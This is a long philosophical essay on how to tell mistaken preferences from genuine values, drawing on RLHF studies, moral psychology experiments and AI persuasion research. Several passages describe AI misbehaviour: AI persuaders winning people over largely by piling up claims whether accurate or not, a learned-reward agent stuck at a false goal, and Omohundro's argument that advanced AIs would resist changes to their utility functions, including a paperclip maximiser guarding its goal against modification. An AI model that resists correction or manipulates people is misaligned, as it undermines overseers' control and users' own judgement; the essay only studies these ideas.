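The same confusion can arise when developers train AI systems on people's stated preferences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) consider someone comparing two videos of a self-driving car, one where it takes a short road along a cliff and one where it takes a long road inland. Two people who both want the car to arrive quickly and safely may prefer different videos because one thinks the car drives well and the other doesn't. A program that treats their answers as if they reflected only values will infer that one of them cares less about safety.

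The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers. One group of participants first watched a car drive well, a second watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos in which the driving was legal but one car was faster and the other more cautious. Of 259 people, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group.

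People who had seen the crashes leaned more towards caution than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious of the two 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

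The videos probably did change what people thought of the car. When people were asked which skills it still needed to learn, those who had seen the crashes wrote comments that a language model rated as showing more concern about its safety. But watching a crash video might also make people care more about avoiding crashes. Either change could make someone choose the cautious driver, and the experiment wasn't designed to tell them apart.

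In a simulation, the researchers could set the judge's beliefs exactly. They used the simulated judge's comparisons to train a program to cross a small grid with cliffs. When the program moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 on average with a judge set to expect this and −8.45 with one set to expect no random moves. But accurate beliefs didn't always help. When the program moved at random a tenth of the time, it scored higher with the judge set to expect no random moves (3.11 against 1.47).

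Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a related error. A woman chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to work out why. If she likes vegetables better, it should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health and would love ice cream, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

Getting this wrong can do more harm than one might expect. Suppose a program moves between three places. Waiting at the start earns 0, the middle place earns −1, and the goal earns 100. The program must pass through the middle place to reach the goal, and then it returns to the start. Each attempt to leave the start succeeds one time in a hundred, so a program that keeps going round earns about 0.97 per step. But suppose the program learned its rewards from people who were pleased to see it in the middle place because the goal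 comes next, and it therefore gives that place a reward of 5. Under the learned rewards, staying in the middle place for ever earns 5 per step, while going round earns only about 1.03. Under the true rewards, staying there earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

They also prove that a standard method of learning from comparisons can produce this mistake. If people judge single steps partly by what they expect to follow, but the program assumes they judge only what they see, then with unlimited data it learns their expectations as if they were rewards. The severe result applies to this simple world, and they say their formal definition of the error is probably too strict for real settings. But something similar happened in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a program trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and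 stayed there.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a shopper is about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate. An assistant that had recorded the trip as one of her final values would still send her to the shop. The belief test can't help this assistant, because it never stored her belief that the trip would get her chocolate.

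### Wanting something that does not exist

The chocolate was there before the earthquake, but some people may build their lives around things that never existed. In an online discussion of whether final values can rest on a misunderstanding of reality, one participant thought hers did. Her values seemed to assume that the state of the universe matters objectively and that she will exist forever, but she believed neither. Whenever she remembered this, she felt that her concern for her own life made no sense, and then she forgot about it and ate a turkey sandwich.

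Another participant replied with a version of the belief test. If her values depended on those ideas, they should weaken as she stopped believing them. They evidently didn't weaken for long, which suggests that she would go on caring about her life without the ideas. But she may never have given them up completely, because she kept noticing that she was assuming them again. The test is hard to run on a belief that returns as soon as a person stops thinking about it.

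Participants also discussed medieval people who burned cats for entertainment, and whether later generations acquired new values or learned something about cats. One participant argued that people now have other entertainment, see less death and cruelty, and know that animals are much more like humans than they once seemed, but wasn't sure what would count as evidence for either answer. It's also unclear whether we reason fairly about such changes. We like to say that a cruel person who becomes kind had valued animals all along and that something was masking it, but we are less inclined to say that a kind person who becomes cruel had never valued them.

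The belief test works the same way whether a person becomes kinder or crueler. If a man burns cats because he thinks they feel nothing, and stops when he finds out that they suffer, his cruelty was a mistake. If a kind man starts burning cats because somebody has convinced him that they feel nothing, his new cruelty is a mistake for the same reason. A man who knows that cats suffer, and enjoys watching it, has no such belief to correct. Someone who gives up burning cats because he has found something more amusing hasn't discovered an error either. We know too little about what medieval cat-burners believed to say which of these men they resembled.

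A bigger change occurs when a person's whole picture of the world turns out to be wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is a model of what the world contains. Suppose an engineer builds a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. It can't evaluate anything until it translates its goal into the new terms.

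De Blanc tried to find a rule for such translations. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. His program looks for a way to match the old and new positions so that the two models agree on what the agent would see and where it would end up. In the best result from ten runs, the right-hand end of the new corridor corresponded to the right-hand end of the old one, and the extra position in the middle corresponded about equally to the two old middle positions. So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most of us would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also relies on the two models being similar, so it is least useful when the agent's model changes most.

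People may face the same problem. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house until a prankster replaces its picture of the world with particle physics. Its utility function needs coins as inputs, but the new picture contains none, so the function crashes. Our everyday picture contains ourselves, other people and inanimate matter, and we think of pain as something attached to a person, but physics has no such labels. Wei Dai thinks we avoid the robot's problem by keeping the old picture and consulting physics only for particular questions. He doubts that this would still work if people could have a million copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

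A reader of his post wasn't worried, since learning that apples consist of atoms had never made them harder to eat. This is surely right for most values, because the things they are about, like apples, still exist. Another reader distinguished learning that something isn't fundamental from learning that it isn't real. Temperature and apples aren't fundamental, but we can in principle say which arrangements of matter they are. A value directed at them contains no error that physics could correct, though it may become vague in unusual cases. A value directed at ghosts does contain such an error, because no arrangement of matter is a ghost.

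If there is no God, religious devotion is the obvious example of a value directed at something unreal. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* calls a believer's loss of faith a clear case of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, because a former believer's world still contains herself, other people and matter. But one of his readers pointed out how much might change for someone who always put avoiding God's displeasure first. Almost any action makes that displeasure slightly more or less likely, so the wish to avoid it would have decided nearly all her choices. After losing her faith, she would have to rely on preferences that had hardly ever affected what she did.

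We can describe her former devotion in three ways. She may have valued God for his own sake, as a child values the cake his mother promised to bake. If there is no cake, the child is disappointed, but wanting it wasn't a mistake. She may instead have valued God as a means to something else, such as a sense of purpose, in which case her devotion was a mistake, like Hugo's refusal. Or she may have thought that God made other things good. Then her concern for honesty or for the poor also depended on the belief, and it should disappear with her faith unless she has another reason to care about them.

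These descriptions lead to different verdicts, but they all fit what a believer might do and say while she still believes. If she stops believing, what she still cares about would help us choose between them. It wouldn't settle the question completely, because losing one's religion also changes one's friends and habits, which can change what a person wants without correcting any belief.

### Do moral attitudes survive correction?

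Psychologists have tried to remove the factual basis of a moral judgement to see whether the judgement remains. In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 American students about acts that seem wrong but supposedly hurt nobody. In the best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a laboratory eats a piece of a donated human body that was about to be burned.

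Only 20 per cent of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was all right, and 13 per cent said the same of what the woman did. The interviewer challenged the students' reasons. If they mentioned birth defects, he reminded them of the contraception. Many ran out of reasons but still called the act wrong, a reaction the researchers called moral dumbfounding. If we take it at face value, their condemnation does not depend on a false belief, because it persisted after they learned that nobody came to harm.

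In three studies published in 2015, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman asked whether people believed the story's claim that the siblings' act was harmless. Many participants didn't. Others thought it was wrong to break such a rule even if nobody suffered. When the researchers set aside everyone who endorsed either kind of reason, hardly any cases of dumbfounding remained.

People who doubt the story may be reasonable. Siblings who do this in real life would seriously risk damaging their relationship, and Julie and Mark couldn't have known that they would be fine. We blame drunk drivers even when they don't hit anyone. Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected in 2020 that ticking a reason on a list doesn't show that a judgement rests on it. They found that few participants thought of the harm for themselves, endorsed it as a reason and also applied the same reasoning to other cases.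 When they excluded only people who both mentioned a reason and endorsed it, they found dumbfounding again.

So these studies don't give a single answer for everyone who condemns Julie and Mark. Someone who would approve if convinced that the act was harmless is like Hugo, while someone who thinks the rule matters in itself is more like Iris. An interviewer can't tell them apart just by announcing that there was no harm, because the test requires the person to give up the belief that there was, and people can hear the announcement without giving it up.

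Attitudes to genetically modified food raise a similar problem. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed American residents in 2016 and found that 64 per cent opposed it. Of these opponents, 71 per cent (45 per cent of the whole sample) agreed that it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however minor the risks. The researchers called them absolute opponents and suggested that evidence about risks and benefits wouldn't change their minds. Absolute opponents were also more disgusted than others at the idea of eating such food.

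If nearly half of Americans would oppose the food even after learning that it was safe, then by the belief test their opposition is a value and not a factual mistake. But people in the survey only predicted how they would react if the risks were minor; the researchers didn't convince them that the risks were minor and then ask again. A person who is sure that the food is dangerous may agree with a strongly worded statement to show how much she opposes the food. Royzman and colleagues argued in 2020 that many apparent absolutists are in fact thinking about consequences.

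Hugo's answer would also have been unreliable if the doctor had asked whether he would refuse the treatment "whatever the risk". He might have said yes without ever having seriously imagined that the risk could be one in a hundred. People's predictions of what they would think in other circumstances are weaker evidence than what they think once they believe the circumstances have changed.

### When the belief comes from the value

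The test is clearest when a belief supports a preference, as Hugo's estimate of the risk supported his refusal. Sometimes the preference comes first and produces the belief, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Someone who finds genetically modified food disgusting may look for signs that it is dangerous and be easily persuaded by them. If a scientist then shows her that it doesn't cause allergies, she worries about pesticides, and once that worry is answered, she worries about farmers.

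Each of her beliefs may be false, and she may sincerely give each one as her reason for objecting. If we corrected only one, she would still object, and we might call her opposition a value too soon, since the other beliefs could still be supporting it. If we corrected all of them and she still objected, we would have good evidence that her opposition didn't depend on any of them. But people can nearly always think of another possible danger, so it is hard to know when we have corrected every relevant belief.

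A researcher can check how the person treats evidence when she has nothing at stake. If she accepts a certain kind of study about tyres but dismisses the same kind about tomatoes, the tomatoes probably matter to her for some other reason. Tsakas's method could also show whether her bets reflect a distorted belief or a different way of valuing money. It would show what she believes, but not whether her disgust made her believe it.

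Once we know that the disgust came first, her opposition counts as a value under the belief test, but she may not see it that way. She has always said she objects because the food is dangerous, and she may be embarrassed to find that she would object anyway. She might then decide that disgust is a bad reason to ban a food that could help other people, or that some things are too unnatural to eat, however safe they are. She has all the facts in either case, so she can't settle the question by correcting a false belief.

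## Second test: would good arguments change the person's mind?

Someone could argue with the woman who finds genetically modified food disgusting even after she has all the facts. They might ask whether she would accept a ban on her favourite cheese because a neighbour finds it disgusting. Under the persuasion test, her opposition is a mistake if good arguments would lead her to give it up, and a value if they wouldn't. The cheese argument is an appeal to treat two similar cases alike, and it doesn't correct any false belief about food. The persuasion test can therefore identify errors that the belief test misses.

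The test is appealing because nobody expects to argue a paperclip maximiser into caring about people. In an online discussion of whether such a machine would be mistaken about morality, one participant said it could know what is moral and not care, since a decision procedure can work with any utility function. If you explained suffering to the machine, it would use the explanation to get more paperclips. But a man may drop a grudge when a friend asks how he would feel in the other person's place. The question seems to have worked because the grudge conflicted with something he already cared about, and his friend cares about it too.

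When an argument changes someone's mind, they may not have held the new value all along. Imagine a paperclip maximiser with a programming fault that replaces its goal whenever it reads a certain sentence. Someone could use that sentence to "persuade" it to care about people, but it would not have cared about them all along. People have similar weak points, because they defer to confident speakers, want their friends' approval and get tired of arguing. So we still have to ask whether the argument worked through the person's values or through something else.

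### Persuaded too easily, or not at all

Suppose Leon promised his dying father that he would keep the family orchard. A friend argues that breaking a promise is wrong only if it hurts the person it was made to, and that nothing can hurt the dead. Leon can't find a flaw in this, so he sells the orchard. By the persuasion test, his loyalty was a mistake. But the friend's first premise is doubtful, since most people think a man who breaks a promise to his wife wrongs her even if she never finds out or suffers for it. Leon didn't think of that example, and he may have lost a real value because his friend was better at arguing.

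We have to know which arguments are good before we can use the test. To dismiss Leon's change of mind because his friend's argument was bad, we would have to judge the disputed premise, which is a claim about what matters. Anyone who decides whether that premise is true has largely decided whether Leon's loyalty was a mistake. We could instead call an argument good if Leon would accept it after thinking it through as well as possible. But that turns the test into the standard of an improved self, and Leon's improved selves might disagree with one another.

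The test can also fail when an argument doesn't change someone's mind. Leon's sister hears the same argument and refuses to sell. She may value the promise for its own sake, or she may have told everyone for years that she would never sell and be too embarrassed to back down, in which case she would resist a sound argument as firmly as a bad one. Other people resist because they can't follow the argument or dislike the person making it. Her refusal is better evidence of a value if she readily changes her mind about other things in response to good arguments. Even then, the test can't show that a coherent Caligula is mistaken, because no argument would change his mind.

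### The line between argument and manipulation

Nearly everyone would say that hypnosis, threats and drugs don't count as arguments. The difficult cases involve only talking. We need a rule that separates argument from manipulation, and the rule must not depend on already knowing which preferences are mistakes. Here are four candidates, each with a counterexample in both directions:

| Rule for a fair argument | Manipulation that it allows | Honest persuasion that it forbids |
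|---|---|---|
| All its premises are true | A sect's recruiter says only true things, and leaves out why most members quit | A doctor gives a sound case for a treatment but gets one minor figure wrong |
| The person would approve of the method | A convert asks the sect to keep him awake and chanting until his doubts go away | A vain man disapproves of anyone questioning him |
| The change survives hearing the other side | The recruiter warns a student that her parents will object out of jealousy, so she ignores them | A friend persuades a woman to leave a violent husband, and he talks her round |
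| The order of the points makes no difference | A government repeats one slogan every day for years | Parents accept a vaccine if a nurse describes the disease first, but otherwise walk out |

Combining the rules would stop some of this manipulation, but it would also forbid everything in the last column and might still allow a good deal of manipulation. Suppose a lonely man joins a friendly community whose members tell him only the truth and encourage him to listen to their critics. He approves of all this and comes to share their values, mostly because he wants to stay. It's hard to say whether anyone has manipulated him, since many people get their values from their friends in much the same way.

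People are also bad at noticing whether the premises they hear are true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders tried to win people over to various British policies, and an automated system checked the persuaders' factual claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). So a person who changed her mind in one of these conversations could not rely on her impression that the arguments were honest. A fact-checker could help her with factual claims, but not with a premise like the one about promises to the dead.

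The rule about order would exclude a lot of careful thinking. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and order affected all three groups by similar amounts. Among the philosophers who saw the switch version of the trolley problem before the push version, 62 per cent later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw the push version first.

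The same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, then looked for conditions that would reduce these effects. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was the switch case. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar or drops a person in front of it through a trapdoor. Flipping the switch received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Of those who judged the push case, 24 per cent rated it the same as the switch when the switch came first, and 45 per cent did when the push came first.

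Order affected the philosophers at least as much as the others. Even among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases the same rose from 26 to 56 per cent when the switch case came second. Half of all participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other half, but order affected them just as much.

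Wording also affected philosophers' choices. When they read how many people would "die" in a disaster, 79 per cent chose a risky rescue plan over a safe one. When they read equivalent numbers for how many would "be saved", 32 per cent chose the risky plan.

Suppose a philosopher thinks that pushing is worse than flipping the switch, then reads the push case first and decides that the two are equally bad. We can't infer that her earlier view was a mistake, because she might have kept it if she had read the cases in the other order. Nobody was trying to manipulate her, but someone could do so by choosing the order.

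This evidence is limited because participants in the reflective group typically spent only about a minute and a half on the first case, and they judged cases rather than hearing arguments. Months of debate might reduce the effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also failed to repeat their earlier finding that the order of cases affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. This time, 59 per cent endorsed it after seeing the switch case first and 62 per cent after seeing it second. They are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would resist the effects of order and wording, though they have found no evidence of this.

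### A class on eating meat

A philosophy class is closer to the persuasion test, because students spend time on an actual argument. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,332 students in four large classes at a Californian university (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). About half read an article arguing that people's enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a film about it in their own time. The others had a similar lesson on giving to charity. Before the study, Cokelet and Singer expected the students taught about meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

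About a week later, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

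By the persuasion test, this looks like evidence that some students were mistaken to accept factory-farmed meat. But the article also described how farms treat animals, so a student who hadn't known this may have corrected a false belief, which the belief test already covers. The teaching assistants in the meat sections were all vegetarians, and other students may have wanted to be like them. Among one assistant's students, 59 per cent agreed that eating such meat is unethical, compared with 27 per cent among another's.

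A second experiment dealt with some of these possibilities. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, taught 730 students, mostly with assistants who ate meat, and showed the film to about half of them. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no detectable difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't. Receipts were available for only 113 of the students:

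| Group | Purchases containing meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Article, discussion and film | 30% | 21% |
| Article and discussion only | 30% | 25% |
| Other students, no lesson | 31% | 30% |

The fall without the film was barely significant (p = 0.047). Meat purchases also fell among students whose assistants ate meat, from 28 to 23 per cent. So the film and the assistant's example probably don't explain the whole effect, although neither experiment isolated the argument itself. Classmates may also have mattered. At the end of the lesson, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who did ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across discussion groups. In one group, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

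It is also unclear what counts as changing one's mind. In the first experiment, students' opinions about meat were only weakly correlated with what they bought (−0.13). In the second, meat appeared in 20 per cent of purchases by students who said that eating it was unethical and 26 per cent by those who didn't. A student who accepts the argument and then buys a burger may now judge that eating meat is wrong but have given in to temptation. Or she may still think the burger is worth it, and have agreed because that seemed to be the right answer in a philosophy class. Someone using the test has to decide whether her stated opinion or her purchase is better evidence of what she values.

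The lesson on charity may even have had the opposite of its intended effect. Students read an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries that could instead save a life. They averaged −0.33 on a scale from −3 to 3 when asked whether they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries, compared with 0.04 for those who had studied meat. Taken literally, the test suggests that their wish for luxuries is a value, because they kept it after reading a serious argument against it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have reacted against having their spending challenged, or may have realised how much they would have to give up. The second explanation would support calling the wish a value, but resentment at being challenged would be little evidence of what they value.

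### Discovering a value or replacing it

A student who stops eating meat after hearing an argument in class might say she discovered that she had cared about animals all along. The argument might instead have given her a new value. The persuasion test works only if her description is right, because if the argument replaced one value with another, her old preference was not a mistake.

Two LessWrong users disagreed about whether such discoveries are possible. One said the site had changed how they thought about their goals in life but not their utility function, because nobody had operated on their brain. The other answered that a utility function, as decision theorists use the term, changes whenever a person's choices change enough. So if someone chose differently before "discovering" part of their utility function, the discovery was really a change. The first user accepted they had probably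 misused the term, but insisted that their thinking about what to aim for in life had still changed.

The second user was right about the term. But like the strict version of revealed preference, that definition leaves no room for mistaken preferences, so the persuasion test could never find one. To say that the student discovered a value, we need evidence that she already had a concern her lunches didn't reflect. Suppose she had always felt uneasy driving past slaughterhouses and paid extra for eggs from hens kept outdoors. The argument may then have shown her that her lunches conflicted with that concern. If she had shown no such signs but admired her teaching assistant, she more likely acquired a new value.

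Her later behaviour is also informative. If she discovered a concern for animals, we would expect it to affect other choices, such as whether she buys leather, and to last after the class ends. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante tested a lesson about the climate and health effects of meat on students in economics classes. The share of their meals that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. The lesson may not have uncovered a lasting value, or the students' habits may simply have been strong.

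None of these signs is conclusive. Someone who has just changed her mind may remember an unease she never felt. She may also have had no settled view of animals before the class and formed one while listening to the argument. In that case she neither discovered a value nor replaced one, and it would be misleading to call her earlier lunches mistakes.

### When the persuader gets better

The persuasion test would be most useful if persuaders succeeded mainly when they had good arguments, but experiments with AI systems suggest that success also depends heavily on other things. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.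 The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. If being persuaded showed that their opposition was a mistake, many more of them would count as mistaken after talking to an AI system than after talking to a person, although the policies were the same.

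The AI systems said much more than the debaters, averaging 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against them. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, but the number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well. This doesn't fit the idea that the AI systems were persuasive only because they had found more good arguments. The researchers can't tell whether each claim adds a little, whether making more claims raises the chance of mentioning the one that matters to the listener, or whether people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. If people are responding to the length of the list, a change of mind would reveal very little about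 their values.

Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months later, among people who answered a follow-up survey, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by about 7 pence. When people got a new bonus months later, neither effect was detectable. People may have forgotten arguments that had really moved them, but it is hard to believe that most of them had discovered a lasting value. Opinions about policies also depend heavily on factual beliefs, so the main experiments may provide little evidence about final values.

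An AI system could become even more persuasive by writing many replies and sending only the one most likely to work. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares this to having a team of speechwriters. It would weaken the test. Suppose half of a person's preferences are mistakes, and a typical argument talks her out of a mistake four times in ten and out of a real value one time in ten. If such an argument changes her mind, the chance that the preference was a mistake is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent.

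Suppose the persuader has 20 such arguments, can predict which will work on her, and each has the same independent chance of success. At least one will almost certainly change her mind if she is mistaken, but the probability is still 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, if she holds a real value. So if she changes her mind, the chance that she was mistaken is only about 53 per cent, barely more than before the conversation. If all 20 arguments fail, that would be strong evidence of a real value if the failures were independent, but a stubborn person may reject all 20 for the same reason.

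This makes it hard to decide whether to let a powerful AI argue with people about their own values. Wei Dai discussed the question with Rohin Shah, who led the study that learned simulated agents' biases. It came up while they were talking about how an AI might learn a person's utility function. Wei Dai suggested that the AI first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value. They might ask for a safe place to think and talk, with some help from the AI but no strong pressure from it. The AI would then learn their full values only from lives that went that way.

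Shah replied that this proposal treats everything people do as a possible mistake except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this assumption was better than most, but that it could still be wrong. For example, people may say they want to be free from manipulation when they would be better off letting the AI make arguments to them about what they care about.

Wei Dai agreed that he was almost certainly wrong about some of what he wanted for his life. He said he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him about his values safely and with good results. If he did know, he might well let it, and save himself the trouble and risk of working out his values alone. Shah accepted that the AI would not learn people's true utility function from Wei Dai's proposal, but thought it might come close enough for a great future.

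Another participant in the discussion hoped that the order in which he heard new arguments would rarely decide whether something very important to him stayed important, as long as any pressure people put on him was designed to be helpful. An AI that chose its arguments for their effect on him could break that condition, and he might not notice. Refusing to listen would protect his mistakes along with his values, but if he listened, he would need to choose safeguards beforehand, using the judgement that the arguments might later change.

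## Third test: would the person remove the disposition, and regret it?

In the self-modification test, we imagine a safe pill that removes one disposition and leaves the rest of the person unchanged. If the person would take the pill and not regret it afterwards, the disposition was a mistake. Most people with a fear of lifts would presumably take a pill for it, but hardly any parent would take one that removed their love for their children.

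The test works well for an agent with a clear utility function. Suppose a machine wants only paperclips and expects to make 100. It would make 120 without its habit of anchoring on irrelevant numbers, so it removes the habit. It then considers a change that would make it want staples instead, after which it would make 1,000 staples and 10 paperclips. Its present utility function counts only paperclips, so it values the change at 10 and staying the same at 120, and refuses the change. The machine keeps its utility function and removes what obstructs it, which is the division Goetz wanted for people.

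In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would, for this reason, protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk on the Self-Aware Systems website (2009), he added that this holds whatever the goal is and however the system works. *Will an AI's utility function change over time?* gives the usual human example, a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he thinks murder is terrible and knows that he would commit it if he took the pill.

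Omohundro allowed for exceptions, and some of them are problems for the test. An agent vulnerable to blackmail might do better if it gave itself a strong dislike of giving in, provided the blackmailers knew about it. A student who longs to be a diplomat but finds papers on foreign policy boring might want a pill that made her enjoy them. Both would be changing what they want for its own sake, and neither would have to regret it. But it would be odd to call the student's boredom an error when it was only inconvenient.

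### Before and after

People don't have a utility function written down that they could consult about each pill. We can only ask what they think of a change beforehand and what they would think of it afterwards, and the two answers can combine in four ways:

| | Glad afterwards | Sorry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the change beforehand | A smoker loses her craving | A shy man stops worrying about what people think of him, and offends his friends |
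| Doesn't want it beforehand | Gandhi takes the murder pill | A drug's side effect takes away a pianist's pleasure in music |

By this test, the smoker's craving was a mistake and the pianist's pleasure wasn't. In the other two cases the person gives conflicting answers, and we need a reason to prefer one answer.

We readily side with Gandhi's earlier self, but that may only be because we share his opinion of murder. Suppose a contented murderer refuses a pill that would make him peaceful, someone secretly gives it to him, and he is grateful for the rest of his life. Like Gandhi, he rejects the change beforehand and approves of it afterward, but most of us would side with his later self. So no general rule about earlier and later selves explains both reactions.

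The belief test can explain the shy man's case if he didn't foresee that he would offend anyone. If he foresaw it and thought it was a fair trade-off, his two answers reflect different views of how much friendship matters.

Even when the answers agree, they can mislead. A man who loves expensive wine might gladly take a pill that made him enjoy cheap wine just as much, and he would be richer and have no regrets. Yet his love of good wine was never a mistake, and if good wine were free, he would probably refuse the pill. People want to lose some dispositions because they are expensive to satisfy, and the test can't distinguish these from errors unless we also ask what the person would choose if satisfying them were free.

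### "I'll be glad I did it"

Once the machine wants staples, it will approve of having 1,000 of them. We could have predicted that approval without knowing anything about the merits of staples, so it is no evidence that wanting paperclips was wrong.

A student raised this problem in an online discussion, *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*. The student asked whether, if later approval counts, it would be good to build an AI that made everyone want a universe full of tiny smiley faces and then provided one. Another participant replied with a hypothetical threat to sneak into the student's house that night and rewire the student's brain to be bent on mass murder. Faced with that threat, you would warn somebody rather than buy knives today to help your future self. The participant agreed that people often care whether their future selves get what they want, but thought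 this was only one of the things people care about now.

The student was not entirely satisfied. Their own values had already changed several times, and they didn't want the old ones back. They were comfortable with changes that came from many small experiences they hardly understood, but not with a change made by an alien force, even though they would understand it fully. They also compared giving cake to someone who dislikes it with first making that person like cake. The second plan seemed better if the aim was to satisfy people, but it still felt wrong. One explanation is that ordinary experience tends to change people's values through things they already care about, and rewiring needn't. But ordinary experience often doesn't either, as when someone picks up the values of the people around them.

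In Gandhi's case, later approval misleads because something has corrupted him. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) argued in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* that it can also mislead when nothing has corrupted the person. In one of her cases, a teenage girl is deciding whether to have a baby now or wait until she is older. If she has the baby now, she will love it and be glad she didn't wait, because a later child would have been a different child. Her gladness will be reasonable, but it doesn't show that she should have the baby now, because it comes from her love for a particular child who doesn't exist when she decides.

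The same thing can happen with the pill. Someone who gives up a strong ambition may later be happily married to a person he would never have met otherwise. He can be glad about how things went without having been wrong to be ambitious.

Later approval is better evidence when it comes from values the change didn't affect. The former smoker approves of losing her craving because she cares about her health and her children, as she did before she lost it. Gandhi after the pill can cite only his new enthusiasm for killing. This distinction helps with many real cases, but it assumes that the unaffected values are sound. The extortionist whose pity kept interfering with his work could take a pill to remove it and be glad afterwards, judging by everything else he wants.

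### Siding with the earlier self

Parfit gives an example of a man who trusts his earlier judgement completely. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can't revoke without his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self.

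In the online discussion, one participant reasoned that a paperclip maximiser would behave in much the same way if it knew that someone would change its goal in a year or two. It might pay somebody to destroy it unless it went on making paperclips, or build other machines to continue the work. The participant suggested that people could write down what they want and read it every day, or bet money on keeping to it, but warned that this could make them very unhappy once they had changed.

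The nobleman example is persuasive partly because many readers admire his generosity. If he were instead a young fanatic who made his wife promise never to let him become tolerant, few would want her to keep her word. And if the nobleman changed his mind because he discovered that the gift would ruin the peasants, the belief test would favour his later self.

Harry Frankfurt's account of the will gives a more principled reason to trust the earlier judgement. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want, which Frankfurt called a second-order desire. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt thought such a person can identify with one of these desires and regard the other as an outside force. A willing addict takes the same drug and is happy with his craving.

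The pill question tests for second-order desires. The unwilling addict would take the pill and the willing addict would refuse it, though someone who saw only their behavior around the drug might think they wanted the same thing. The unwilling addict also answers before the pill has changed him, so it can't have caused his answer.

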